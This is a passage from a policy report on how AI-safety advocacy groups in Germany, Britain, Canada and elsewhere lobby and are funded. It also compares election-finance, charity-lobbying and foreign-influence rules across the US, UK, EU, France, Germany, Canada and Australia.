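| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | €0 | 0.00 FTE | 3 | about €38.5 million |
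| ControlAI | February–December 2025 | €0 | 0.00 FTE | 1 | €110,001–120,000 |
| PauseAI Germany | 2025 | €0 | 0.00 FTE | 7 | €0 |

KIRA (in English, the Centre for AI Risks and Impacts) is the only one of the four with declared spending. Its 2025 figures in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) come to about €51,000 per full-time lobbyist. That is well under half the Future of Life Institute's rate in Brussels, perhaps because KIRA pays less or counts fewer of its office costs. If ControlAI's work in Ottawa cost the same per person, nine months of it would have cost about €38,000, so the earlier estimate could be far too high.

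KIRA's spending more than doubled from the 2024 figure in the Bundestag's register. Most of its 2025 donations came from the GTR Foundation, which gave between €110,001 and €120,000.

The think tank KIRA says it campaigned for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models and to place binding duties on their developers instead of only on users. After the December 2023 compromise, it urged the German government to approve the text in the Council. Germany did so in February 2024, along with the other 26 member states. But the government had many other reasons to accept a compromise that had taken months to negotiate, including pressure from those countries.

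More recently, KIRA has asked Germany to create an AI Security Institute. In March 2025 it sent a three-page paper to the chancellor's office, the foreign ministry and the ministries for digital affairs and the economy. KIRA wants an independent scientific body without regulatory powers that could identify threats to national security and advise the government. The body would be a state-owned company, exempt from a rule that limits pay at publicly funded institutions, with eventual access to classified information. Such an institute could be worth far more than KIRA's lobbying budget. But Germany's AI industry association has also asked for a national safety institute, according to its entry in the Bundestag's register (2026), so KIRA could not claim sole credit for one.

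Some of KIRA's work has little to do with restraining frontier AI. In September 2025 it sent MPs and ministries a 31-page study on how to expand German computing capacity, with proposals for faster planning permission and better security at data centres. Its declared lobbying costs include that work, so it spent less than the declared total on safety.

### Why ControlAI's zero is not the cost of its German campaign

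ControlAI's entry in the Bundestag's register looks inconsistent with the organisation's own account. The entry shows no lobbying costs or staff between February and December 2025. Miotti wrote in March 2026 that ControlAI had one staffer in Germany and that, over the previous two months, the number of lawmakers it had briefed in Germany and Canada combined had risen from about 50 to more than 100.

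The dates may explain this, because ControlAI first registered on 19 January 2026 and could have started lobbying in Germany that month, after the period the zeros cover. Miotti does not separate Canada from Germany, so the 50 earlier briefings could all have taken place in Canada, and his account does not establish that anyone lobbied German MPs for ControlAI in 2025.

The organisation's legal structure might also explain the missing costs. An early version of the entry, in the Bundestag's *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026), identifies the registrant as CONTROL AI US INC, the American branch, and the German staffer may work for a different part of the organisation. But that would not explain why the entry still named Miotti as the only lobbyist in November 2026. If the staffer was still meeting German politicians then, readers should be able to find the staffer's name in the register.

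The entry also gives little information about ControlAI's donors. The American branch received between €110,001 and €120,000 from Secure Future Research, which has the same name as the company that trades as ControlAI in Canada. If they are the same organisation, the register records a transfer within ControlAI and does not identify the original donors.

The campaign had little public support in Berlin in its first months. In April 2026 the German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. ControlAI had evidently adapted the page in a hurry, because the statement still said that "Canada should negotiate" an international ban, and the page invited members of the House of Lords to sign. More German politicians may have signed since.

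The Future of Life Institute's zeros are harder to explain by timing, because it has been on the Bundestag's register since 2022. Its entry describes occasional events and direct meetings with politicians, and names three lobbyists. A staff figure that rounds to 0.00 FTE means at most about nine hours of work in a year. The institute may have done almost no lobbying in Berlin in 2025, or it may have attributed the work to its Brussels team. The entry now lists only one specific goal, a treaty on autonomous weapons, which suggests Germany was not a priority for its work on the AI Act.

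The Future of Life Institute's €38.5 million in donations also does not show how much it spent in Germany. The institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* list $45.2 million in contributions worldwide, about the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. Nearly all of it came from the Lightcone Foundation.

### PauseAI's volunteers

PauseAI wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Longterm Wiki counts 16 national chapters and puts the movement's total funding at $715,000 from its founding in May 2023 to December 2025. That is about $270,000 a year, or about $17,000 per chapter if it were divided equally and none went to central staff, the website or international campaigns.

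PauseAI's central organisation is a Dutch foundation with charitable tax status, according to its *Legal Information*. In an undated plan, PauseAI reports about €90,000 in the bank and says almost everyone who works on its campaigns is a volunteer. It has given more than €40,000 in small grants to community projects and receives free Google advertising worth up to $10,000 a month.

PauseAI's plan shows how little money reaches national lobbying. If it raised another €600,000, PauseAI would hire a policy director to teach volunteers how to lobby. It would set aside substantial funding for the national and local chapters only with €1.2 million or more. Until then, the chapters get advice, materials and the occasional grant.

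According to the Bundestag's register, PauseAI Germany had 101 members in January 2026 and has registered seven people to lobby politicians, with no costs, paid staff or donations. These zero figures are easier to believe than the Future of Life Institute's because PauseAI Germany's members are volunteers, and the German form asks about people employed in lobbying. The group wants a treaty banning superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. It also wants an international agency to approve large training runs.

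Volunteers can have some influence, as PauseAI's help in preparing a Commons debate in London showed. But their time does not appear in any budget, so comparing groups on spending alone would make PauseAI look more efficient than it is. If the seven German lobbyists each gave four hours a week, their time would equal that of about 0.7 full-time employees.

### Paris and the Asia-Pacific

France matters to safety organisations mainly because it influences EU law. It used that influence in 2023 to defend Mistral. CeSIA and SaferAI can approach the French government as domestic organisations.

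Non-profits on France's register of interest representatives, maintained by the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, must declare their annual lobbying costs as a range. They must also describe the decisions they tried to influence and the type of official they contacted, but need not name the official. The register can therefore help show what French advocacy costs, while Canada's is better for finding out which politicians a group has met.

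PauseAI has 16 national chapters, including one in Australia but none in Japan or South Korea. ControlAI said in March 2026 that it planned to set up a presence in every G7 country. That would take it to Tokyo, Paris and Rome, but not to Canberra or Seoul.

### Does the London method work in other parliaments?

ControlAI describes Britain as its "proof of concept" and wants to repeat the campaign elsewhere. The Canadian results suggest that one lobbyist can get meetings quickly in another country. Whether those meetings lead to policy depends more on how the national parliament works.

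Canada's system is the most like Britain's, but its parties control their MPs more tightly. Government backbenchers rarely vote against their leaders, so the support of a few Liberals probably matters less than the same number of rebels would in London. Party discipline can also help a campaign, because a lobbyist who persuades a party's leadership may win over all its MPs at once, as Champoux's signature for the Bloc suggests. Canadian committees can investigate a subject and invite witnesses without the government's approval, which makes hearings a realistic early goal.

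The method will probably work less well in Germany. An individual member of the Bundestag cannot introduce a bill as Alex Sobel did in London, because a bill needs the backing of a parliamentary group or 5% of members. Governing parties negotiate a coalition agreement and usually vote together, so a sympathetic MP in one of them must first convince party colleagues and then the coalition partner. KIRA's approach of sending detailed proposals to ministries and the chancellor's office suits this system better than collecting signatures one by one, although KIRA has not yet won the institute it wants.

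Australia's governing Labor Party can expel MPs who vote against its collective decisions, so backbenchers' signatures are a poor guide to how they will vote. The Senate is a more promising target because the government needs other parties' votes there to pass contested bills. In Japan, the Liberal Democratic Party has traditionally reviewed government bills before they reach parliament, so campaigners would need to persuade its policy committees early.

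In South Korea, any ten members of the National Assembly can propose a bill, and members introduce far more bills than the government does. A campaign like ControlAI's could probably get a bill on superintelligence introduced there sooner than in Berlin, but most members' bills never become law.

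## How do limits on election spending differ from those in the United States?

American law limits how much a donor can give to a candidate, but not how much the donor can spend independently to help that candidate win. An American citizen can therefore spend $10 million independently to help elect candidates who support AI regulation. The UK, Canada and Australia limit independent spending, and France sets low caps on donations and bans corporate money. Large donations to political parties are still possible in the UK and Germany, because neither country caps what a citizen living there can give to a party.

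These rules have barely affected safety organisations so far, but they would matter a great deal if donors or AI companies tried to copy the American approach in London or Berlin.

### The American baseline

After the Watergate scandal, Congress limited both donations to federal candidates and election spending. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on donations but struck down those on spending, including spending by people outside the campaign. It reasoned that paying to spread a political message is a form of speech, which the government can restrict only for a strong reason, such as preventing corruption. The Court thought a large donation might buy a favour from a candidate, but that an advertisement the candidate had no part in was much less likely to do so. Critics answer that candidates usually know who paid for the advertisement and can be just as grateful.

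The donation limits are still in force. For the 2025–26 elections, individuals can give a federal candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for the primary and general election, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). They can also give a national party committee $44,300 a year. They can give another $132,900 a year to each of three special party accounts, which cover costs such as headquarters and legal work (Political Law Briefing, 2025). One person could give a party's main national committee about $443,000 a year in total.

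In the United States, companies cannot give their own money to federal candidates or parties. Their staff and shareholders can instead fund a political action committee (PAC). An established PAC can give each candidate up to $5,000 per election, according to Akin Gump's *FEC Issues New Federal Political Contribution Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2025).

Two rulings in 2010 made these limits much easier to avoid. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed companies and trade unions to spend their own funds on independent election advertising. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court built on that ruling. It held that if independent spending does not corrupt candidates, neither do donations to a group that only spends independently, so the government cannot limit those donations. That decision led to super PACs, which can accept $10 million from one person or company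 and spend it all on a single race.

Super PACs must disclose their donors, but those donors can include non-profits that do not disclose theirs. Political Law Briefing adds that some of these "dark money" non-profits also spend directly on elections, outside the donation limits.

US law bars foreign nationals, except permanent residents, from donating to or spending money on federal, state or local elections. An American subsidiary of a foreign company can spend its US earnings on elections if American citizens or permanent residents make the decision. A European philanthropist therefore could not spend money to help a supporter of AI regulation win a seat in Congress, though the ban does not cover lobbying.

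### British parties can accept large gifts but must limit their spending

British parties can accept donations of more than £500 only from a "permissible donor". The main categories are individuals on a UK electoral register, trade unions, and UK-registered companies that do business in the country. British citizens abroad qualify if they are registered to vote. So do some foreign nationals living in Britain, because they can vote in at least some British elections. The law does not cap how much a permissible donor can give.

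The United Kingdom limits what parties can spend in the 365 days before a general election. Transparency International UK's *What do political parties, politicians and political campaigners spend money on* explains that the limit is a fixed sum for each constituency the party contests. In November 2023 the government raised that sum from £30,000 to £54,010. A party that contests all 632 seats in Great Britain can now spend about £34 million, up from just under £19 million, according to the Institute for Government.

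The increase in the spending limit helps only parties that can raise the extra money. Fisher (2025) found in *Party finance* that Labour's income grew significantly before the 2024 election as the party became more popular. Donations may follow success as well as cause it, so it is hard to tell what a large gift achieves.

A person or organisation that wants to influence an election without giving money to a party is a non-party campaigner, and the rules depend on how much it spends. Most of the thresholds below come from the Electoral Commission's *Non-party campaigner* (2023), the regulator's code of practice.

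| Spending in the year before a general election | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| More than £700 | The campaigner must have a recognised link to the UK |
| More than £10,000 | The campaigner must notify the Electoral Commission first |
| More than £20,000 in England, or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland | The campaigner must report spending and donations |
| More than £250,000 | The report must include an auditor's statement |
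| About £700,000 | Maximum for a campaign across the whole UK |

The UK maximum consists of four separate limits, one for each nation. Bates Wells' *New spending limits for non-party campaigners* lists £586,549 for England and much smaller sums for the others. The four limits total about £762,000, but a campaign that spread its money evenly across the UK would reach the English limit after spending about £700,000.

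Campaigners also face a limit of about £17,500 in any one constituency, up from £9,750 before the 2023 changes (Stone King, 2024). Those who support only one party have much lower national limits, such as £3,456 in Wales. A wealthy donor in Britain therefore cannot spend millions to defeat one politician, as a super PAC may in a US congressional district.

These limits apply only to "regulated campaign activity". Spending counts if a reasonable person would think it was meant to influence how people vote. The Electoral Commission considers whether the material asks people to vote a certain way, how positive or negative it is about a party or type of candidate, and how close to an election it appears. A long-running campaign on an issue is unlikely to count. The code also excludes messages that go only to people who have chosen to receive them.

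Most of ControlAI's work in London probably falls outside the rules, because its staff brief politicians rather than voters and its statement has signatories from several parties. Emails to its mailing list would not count either. But if ControlAI ran newspaper advertisements naming the candidates who had signed a month before an election, that spending probably would count. An American non-profit with no British organisation could spend only £700 on such advertisements.

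The 365-day period creates a risk for campaigners because a prime minister can call an early election, and the law then applies to spending from before the announcement. The code's test reduces the risk because it is based on what a reasonable person would have thought at the time, so an ordinary issue campaign does not become electoral just because an election follows. Burnham has ruled out an early election, according to UA.News' *UK may cut electoral bill review to under five days*, which relays a report in The Guardian.

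British law bans paid political advertising on TV and radio all year round, including advertisements meant to change the law. A safety organisation could call for a ban on superintelligence on a paid billboard but not in a television advertisement.

### What the Representation of the People Bill would change

By 26 November 2026 the Representation of the People Bill, the government's reform of election law, had passed the Commons and was at committee stage in the Lords. Peers had not yet examined its political finance rules, Kambo reports in *Loose ends* (2026), an analysis for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. The government had proposed almost 300 amendments to its own bill, 180 of them in the latest batch, so details could still change.

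The most important new limit would stop British voters who live abroad from giving more than £100,000 a year in total. Dixon (2026), in *Rycroft Review response letter to parliamentary parties*, explains that the cap would cover loans as well as gifts and add together what a donor gives to different parties. A donor who moved back to Britain would stay under the cap until they had lived there for a full calendar year, so someone who returned in 2026 would be capped until the end of 2027.

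The cap would apply to donations from 25 March 2026, when the government announced it. Once the rule took effect, parties would have 60 days to return any donations made since that date that broke it. Dixon, the minister responsible, wants to prevent a rush of large donations before the bill becomes law. The government also argues that foreign money is harder to trace, and that it is unfair for people who pay little British tax to make unlimited donations.

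At present, a company can donate on the day it registers, whoever owns it and wherever its money comes from, according to the UK government's *Tougher rules on political interference to keep UK elections secure*. Under new conditions listed in the government's *Political finance* (2026), a company would need to have its headquarters in the UK, and British voters or resident British citizens would need to own or control most of it. The government first proposed to limit a company's donations according to its revenue, but changed this to post-tax profit after a review by Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant.

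The ownership test would probably exclude the British subsidiaries of American AI companies, including Google DeepMind. The profit test could also exclude many start-ups, since AI developers often lose money for years. MHCLG's *The Rycroft Review* (2026), the response from the ministry in charge of election law, promises a definition of profit that would accommodate legitimate companies that are not set up to make a profit.

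The bill would also tighten the rules on donations that are hard to trace. It would treat any gift in cryptocurrency as coming from an impermissible donor, without the usual exemption for small gifts (Hansard, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). Parties would need to assess the risk that any donation over £11,180 came from an illegitimate source. Unincorporated associations, such as clubs that collect money for a party, would have to register and report their gifts at lower thresholds.

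None of this would limit donations from wealthy people who live in Britain. Transparency International UK (2026) complains that the government has tightened the rules on who can donate without limiting the size of donations. The Liberal Democrats' *Lib Dems warn Burnham must "walk the walk" on cleaning up politics* says the government voted down the party's amendment for a general cap. UA.News reports that two cryptocurrency billionaires have given Reform UK £72 million. That is more than twice what a party can spend in the year before an election, though the party can also spend the money earlier or on costs the limit does not cover.

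Ministers have postponed changes to the rules for non-party campaigners. MHCLG agrees that the current rules do too little to stop foreign interference, but wants to consult first to avoid burdening legitimate campaign groups. It has also postponed a ban on foreign-funded online political advertisements. MHCLG's *Protecting UK democracy from hostile actors and foreign interference* (2026) says the government has asked the Electoral Commission to review spending limits for parties, candidates and campaign groups. The £700,000 maximum could therefore change before the next election.

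The Electoral Commission can fine an offender up to £20,000, and it imposed seven penalties totalling £7,450 in 2024/25, according to the House of Lords Library (2026). The current maximum would hardly deter someone with millions to spend, although the Commission can refer serious cases to the police. The government plans to raise the maximum to £500,000 per offence.

### The EU leaves most election rules to its member states

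European political parties, such as the European People's Party, are alliances of national parties. The EU's 2014 regulation on their funding capped donations at €18,000 a year from any one donor. Voters choose between national parties, even in elections to the European Parliament, so the cap has little effect on most elections and national law governs most election money.

France has some of the strictest rules. Companies, associations and trade unions may not donate to candidates or parties. This ban covers Mistral, CeSIA and SaferAI, so none of them can donate to the politicians who protected Mistral in the AI Act negotiations or to those politicians' opponents. A French citizen or resident can give at most €4,600 to candidates per election and €7,500 to parties per year. France also bans paid electoral advertising in the press and audiovisual media for about six months before a vote.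 For the presidential election in April 2027, that period began on 1 October 2026.

Germany relies much more on disclosure. It has no general cap on donations or party spending, and both companies and individuals can donate. A party must immediately report any donation above €35,000 to the Bundestag, which publishes it. Donors from outside the EU who live abroad, however, can give at most €1,000, while citizens of other EU countries can give as freely as Germans. Since a 2024 reform, advertising that an outsider buys for a party can count as a donation to it, so donors cannot easily avoid disclosure by buying the advertising themselves.

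### Political advertising in the EU since October 2025

The EU does set common rules for political advertising. Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025, as Pulse Z reports. Every political advertisement must be labelled and show who paid for it, how much they spent and which election or legislative process it concerns. Advertisers can use personal data for targeting only if the person supplied it and gave separate consent. According to Pulse Z, this makes it almost impossible to build a lawful database of potential voters.

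According to the preamble to the regulation (European Union, 2024), political advertising can spread disinformation, especially if it hides its political nature or its sponsor is outside the EU. The European Parliament's *Greater transparency in paid political advertising* describes a ban on sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election or referendum. The ban also covers EU-based companies that foreigners ultimately own or control. Meta's Irish subsidiary, for example, could not sponsor election advertisements during those months.

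For safety organisations, the definition of political advertising may matter more than the ban on foreign sponsors. The *Draft guidance on political advertising* covers attempts to influence "a legislative or regulatory process" as well as voting. An advertisement urging the Commission to fine OpenAI under the AI Act could therefore need a label at any time of year, even if it named no party. A video that a campaign group paid an online creator to make could need one too. The ban on foreign sponsors applies only to advertising about elections and referendums, so an American foundation could still pay for labelled advertisements about the AI Act.

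Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU before the regulation fully applied, and both blamed its requirements. Meta also stopped accepting ads on social issues, which may include AI regulation. Campaigners can still post for free and buy ads in newspapers or on the street, but they have lost a cheap way to reach people in 27 countries. This probably hurts small groups more than companies that already have large audiences.

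The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Canada, where Google stopped accepting political advertising in 2019 after the government required platforms to keep a public register of it. MHCLG cites both cases in explaining why it has delayed a British ban on foreign-funded advertisements, as it fears that a badly designed rule would also drive out lawful campaigners.

National authorities enforce the EU regulation, and the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* describes a network of contact points that helps them cooperate. As with the AI Act, authorities in different countries could therefore interpret the rules rather differently until they have decided some cases.

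### Canada and Australia

In Canada, only citizens and permanent residents can donate to federal parties and candidates. The annual limit in 2025 was C$1,750 to each party, plus another C$1,750 in total to its candidates and local associations. Canada also limits what third parties, meaning people and groups other than parties and candidates, spend on their own campaigns. During the 2025 election campaign, each could spend about C$600,000 nationally, with a much lower limit in each district. Companies that do business in Canada can campaign as third parties within these limits, but no third party can use foreign money to pay for its campaign.

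The Supreme Court of Canada upheld spending limits on third parties in *Harper v. Canada* (2004). It accepted that the limits restrict free expression but thought Parliament could stop the wealthy from drowning out everyone else. The US Supreme Court had rejected this kind of argument in *Buckley*, holding that the government could not restrict some people's speech to make others' relatively louder. The two countries' rules differ mainly because of that disagreement.

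Australia passed a law in 2025 that sets national caps on donations and spending. A donor can give up to A$50,000 a year to any one recipient, and a further cap limits the donor's total. The largest third-party campaigners can spend up to A$11.25 million nationally, far more than they can in Britain or Canada. Companies can donate within the caps. Australia has banned nearly all foreign donations since 2018.

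### What a donor could do with $10 million

Suppose a donor wants to spend $10 million (about £7.5 million or €8.5 million) to help elect politicians who favour strict rules for frontier AI. The table shows the main options for a citizen who lives in the country, a foreign national who lives abroad, and a company that has local owners and does business in the country.

| Country | Citizen | Foreign national | Company |
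|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The full sum through a super PAC or independent advertising; $7,000 to each candidate | Nothing | The full sum through a super PAC or independent advertising; nothing directly to candidates |
| United Kingdom | The full sum to a party; about £700,000 on an independent campaign | £500 to a party; £700 on an independent campaign | Same as a citizen, but the bill would limit donations to post-tax profits |
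| France | €4,600 per election to candidates; €7,500 a year to parties | Nothing, except for French citizens abroad | Nothing |
| Germany | The full sum to a party | €1,000 per donation, or no limit for EU citizens | The full sum to a party |
| Canada | C$1,750 a year to each party and as much again to its candidates (2025); about C$600,000 on an independent campaign | Nothing | Nothing to parties; about C$600,000 on an independent campaign |
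| Australia (2025 law) | A$50,000 a year to each recipient; up to A$11.25 million on an independent campaign | Almost nothing | Same as a citizen |

Only the US lets the donor spend the full $10 million independently on candidates chosen for their views on AI, with no limit in any one race. Germany comes closest, but the donor would have to disclose advertising for a party and might have to treat it as a donation. Australia's limit of A$11.25 million is worth less than $10 million, and the donor would have to spend the money as a campaigner rather than give it to someone else's campaign.

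In Britain the donor could lawfully give the whole £7.5 million to one party, which would cover about a fifth of the party's maximum spending in the year before an election. But the money would help all of the party's candidates, including those who oppose strict AI rules, and the party would have other priorities, such as taxes, hospitals and immigration. The donor could ask the party's leaders for a promise on AI but could not enforce it. In an American primary, a super PAC can back one candidate against another from the same party over a single disagreement about AI.

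The gap is widest in a single constituency, where a British non-party campaigner can spend about £17,500. An American super PAC could spend the full $10 million in one congressional district, more than 400 times as much. A British MP who angered an AI company would therefore have much less reason than a member of Congress to fear a campaign to unseat them.

A company could still influence British politics by giving millions to a party's headquarters. Under current law, the British branch of an American AI developer can do this if it does business in the country. The branch would lose the right to donate if Parliament passes the bill with its ownership test intact, but a British billionaire with shares in the developer could still give without limit.

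The donor could also spend much of the £7.5 million in Britain before the regulated year begins. Newspaper advertisements about the dangers of AI published two years before an election would not count towards the £700,000 limit. Even a foreign donor could pay for them under the present rules, as long as the advertisements were not part of a campaign for another election at the time.

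## May charities and foreign donors pay for lobbying outside the United States?

Charities and private foreign donors can legally pay for lobbying in Brussels, London and Berlin, usually without a cap. Election law matters much less than charity, tax and disclosure law, because this lobbying mostly takes place between elections and targets officials and legislators. For a safety organisation that depends on American money, the tightest limits often come from US law, which restricts lobbying by tax-exempt charities even when they lobby a foreign parliament.

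### Following a grant from America to Brussels

American charities are known as 501(c)(3) organisations, after the section of the tax code that exempts them from income tax. They include public charities, which usually raise money from many donors, and private foundations, which usually get theirs from one person, family or company. Donors to either kind can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, the charities may not support candidates for office and can do only limited lobbying.

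Private foundations face stricter rules than public charities. According to Alliance for Justice's *International Advocacy* (2024), a guide for non-profits, a foundation must pay a "prohibitive tax" on any money it spends on lobbying. But it can give a general or project-specific grant to a public charity that lobbies.

Suppose an American foundation wants to support a Brussels think tank's work on the AI Act. The project costs $800,000, including $200,000 for lobbying the European Parliament and the Council. The Code of Federal Regulations' *26 CFR § 53.4945-2* (2012) lets the foundation give up to $600,000, the non-lobbying part of the budget, as long as it does not earmark the money for influencing legislation. The think tank has to find the other $200,000 elsewhere. With a general grant, the foundation can skip this calculation and let the think tank decide how to use the money.

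These rules were written for grants to American public charities. The foundation can apply them to a foreign group only if it first establishes, usually with a lawyer's help, that the group is equivalent to one. Otherwise it must supervise the grant and get the recipient's written agreement not to use the money to influence legislation. Even with that restriction, the grant can pay for the think tank's research and free up other donors' money for lobbying.

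The foundation must list the grant in its public tax return. The think tank may also have to name the foundation in the EU Transparency Register, depending on the grant's size. Neither disclosure shows how much lobbying the grant made possible.

### How much an American charity can spend

A public charity can lobby directly, but lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities. The tax code doesn't define "substantial", so since 1976 most public charities have been able to choose a fixed limit instead. Tax Notes describes this limit as a declining percentage of what a charity spends on its exempt purposes. It starts at 20% and falls to 5% for the largest charities, with an overall maximum of $1 million.

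| Yearly spending on exempt purposes | Maximum lobbying spending |
|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 |
| $2 million | $250,000 |
| $17 million or more | $1 million |

Only a quarter of the maximum can go on urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess under the U.S. Code's *Tax on excess expenditures to influence legislation*. It can also lose its tax exemption if it regularly exceeds the limit by more than half. The Future of Life Institute's declared EU advocacy in 2024 cost about $480,000, which would be nearly half of the $1 million maximum if all of it counted as lobbying.

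Another type of non-profit, the 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation, can lobby without limit, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts (Budnovitch 2017). A deductible gift of $1 million can save an American in the top tax bracket up to about $350,000 in federal income tax. Giving the same amount to a 501(c)(4) therefore costs such a donor roughly 50% more than giving it to a charity. The difference would be unlikely to stop a billionaire who wanted to influence the AI Act.

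### Which work abroad counts as lobbying

The American limits on charity lobbying also apply to foreign legislation. *Rev. Rul. 73-440*, a 1973 ruling by the US tax authority (the IRS), holds that "legislation" includes foreign as well as domestic laws. It concludes that an organisation that advocates changes in another country's laws does not qualify as a 501(c)(3) charity.

The regulations behind that conclusion disqualify an organisation only if lobbying is a substantial part of its work, or if it campaigns for a main goal that only legislation can achieve, so the conclusion is not a complete ban. A research institute can occasionally suggest an amendment to an MEP without being disqualified. An organisation that exists solely to get a law against superintelligence passed would probably be disqualified, and would do better as a 501(c)(4).

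Contact with governments counts only if it concerns legislation. Alliance for Justice explains that executive and administrative bodies are not legislatures, so influencing their decisions is generally not lobbying for tax purposes. There is an exception for officials who help to write laws. The Code of Federal Regulations includes appeals to them when the main purpose is to influence legislation. Applied to the work of safety organisations, the rules probably give these results:

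| Activity | Does it count towards the American limits? |
|---|---|
| Asking an MEP to support an amendment to the AI Act | Yes |
| Asking a Commission official to change a draft law | Yes, if that is the main purpose of the contact |
| Asking the AI Office to fine a company | No |
| Proposing stricter wording for the Code of Practice | Probably not |
| Asking British MPs to back Alex Sobel's bill | Yes |
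| Briefing an MP on AI risk without discussing any legislation | Probably not |
| Asking the prime minister to raise AI safety at the G20 | Probably not |

American charities could therefore spend more freely in Brussels once the AI Act had passed, because much of the debate moved from the Parliament and the Council to the AI Office. Some cases are still unclear. The Commission adopts delegated acts, for example, but the Parliament or the Council can block them. Alliance for Justice says ambassadors are generally not legislators because they do not deal with legislation, but the member states' ambassadors in Brussels negotiate EU laws every week.

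Campaigns for an international treaty are also hard to classify as lobbying or not. Alliance for Justice thinks the UN General Assembly probably counts as a legislative body and the UN Secretariat probably does not. Nonprofit Issues' *Is this lobbying?* found no tax ruling on the question.

### Charities in Britain and Germany

British charity law restricts the purposes a charity can have but doesn't limit its spending on political activity. Guidance from the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lets a charity campaign for a change in the law, at home or abroad, if this supports its charitable purpose. A charity can devote most of its resources to political activity for a time, but political activity cannot be its reason for existing. A charity must never support a political party or candidate.

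The courts have applied this test strictly. In *McGovern v Attorney General* (1981), the High Court refused charitable status to a trust set up by Amnesty International because its purposes included changing the laws and decisions of foreign governments. A group formed to win a ban on superintelligence would probably be refused for the same reason. It could still operate as a non-profit company and lobby without limit, but its donors would lose the tax relief. A charity that exists to advance education or research could make many of the same arguments to ministers and keep the relief.

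The rules are stricter in Germany, where a tax-exempt body can do political work only to further one of the purposes listed in the tax code. In a 2019 case about Attac, a network critical of globalisation, the country's highest tax court held that influencing politics is not a charitable purpose in itself. The court also rejected the argument that campaigning for political demands counted as popular education. Attac lost its charitable status, and so did the online campaign group Campact later that year.

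The German list does not mention AI safety, so a safety group has to rely on a listed purpose such as science, education or consumer protection. A study of AI risks with recommendations for ministers would probably qualify as research. A long campaign to get MPs to vote for a ban would be much riskier. As in Britain, a group that loses its status can keep lobbying, but its donors lose their tax deduction and the group may owe tax.

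### The British register of foreign influence

Under the UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, people who try to influence British politics at the direction of a foreign government must register. The scheme covers meetings with ministers and MPs, as well as articles and payments. It requires disclosure but does not ban anything, according to DLA Piper (2026). Registration became mandatory on 1 October 2025, and failure to register can lead to two years in prison, according to the Home Office's *FIRS general factsheet*.

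The Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) defines a "foreign power" as a foreign head of state, a government or part of one, a public authority, or a governing party. Private foundations are not on the list, and the guidance excludes the EU, opposition parties and companies owned by foreign states. A stricter tier covers countries and bodies that the UK government considers a particular risk.

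The guidance lists a letter encouraging a minister to regulate an industry more strictly as one example of political influence. ControlAI could write such a letter with an American foundation's money without registering. But if the Canadian government paid a British think tank to promote its proposed Technology Stability Board to ministers, the think tank would have to register. An unconditional Canadian grant would not require registration, because the scheme applies only when a foreign power directs the work.

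American AI companies benefit from the same exclusion. A Google lobbyist who meets a British minister for the company does not have to register, though one acting on orders from the White House would have to. The scheme therefore shows little about foreign money on either side of the debate over frontier AI.

### The proposed EU directive

In December 2023, the European Commission proposed a similar EU law, a directive that would require anyone lobbying for a non-EU government to register. The European Parliament adopted its position in November 2025 by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions (European Parliament, *Transparency of lobbying carried out on behalf of a third country government*). The member states agreed theirs on 2 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *Transparency of interest representation*, 2026). Parliament and the Council still had to negotiate a common text before the directive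 could become law.

The EU's proposed directive on transparency of interest representation would not normally cover private foreign foundations. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on Transparency of Interest Representation* (2025), a compromise text from June of that year, says that the directive does not impose duties on organisations "merely because they receive funding from abroad". A private body counts as acting for a foreign country only if its actions can ultimately be attributed to that country's government. Authorities would decide this case by case, partly by looking at who controls the body. An American foundation that took instructions from a government could therefore meet the test.

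The text also excludes some government money. A think tank could accept a core grant from a foreign ministry without having to register, as long as it would have received the grant whether or not it lobbied.

The European Parliament similarly wants to avoid a climate of distrust that would deter people outside the EU from funding European organisations, according to its *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025). But its definition of lobbying is broad and includes advertising campaigns, opinion polls and open letters, while the Council's June 2025 text focuses on communication with public officials.

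The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* reports that the Council's version of the directive would let national governments add their own transparency rules and decide the penalties, provided they did not arbitrarily target particular organisations. Power's (2025) *European Parliament Approves Position on Foreign Interest Representation* reports that Civil Society Europe, a network of non-profits, welcomed the Parliament's exclusion of grants but still saw a large risk that governments would use the directive to attack civil society. The network wanted the EU either to withdraw the proposal or to apply the same transparency rules to all lobbying services, wherever the money came from.

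EU law limits how far member states can restrict foreign funding of advocacy groups. In 2017 Hungary passed a law that made organisations with substantial foreign funding register and describe themselves as foreign-supported. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the law violated the free movement of capital and several fundamental rights. An EU government that tried to block American grants to a safety group would probably face the same objection, though a court case can take years.

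### The dispute over NGO funding in the European Parliament

Advocacy groups have faced more hostility in a dispute about public money. In January 2025 the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf alleged that the Commission had paid environmental organisations to lobby for its own climate policies. The Parliament set up a working group to investigate, led by Dirk Gotink of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and Carlo Fidanza of the right-wing ECR group. The Socialists, liberals, Greens and Left boycotted it.

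The group adopted its report on 24 November 2026 by seven votes to five. Giufrè (2026) writes in *Last week, the EPP did it again* that the group found no concrete proof that the Commission had paid organisations to lobby on its behalf, or that anyone had broken EU law. The report still proposes banning the use of EU money for lobbying and advocacy. Organisations that break the ban would lose access to EU funding for at least five years.

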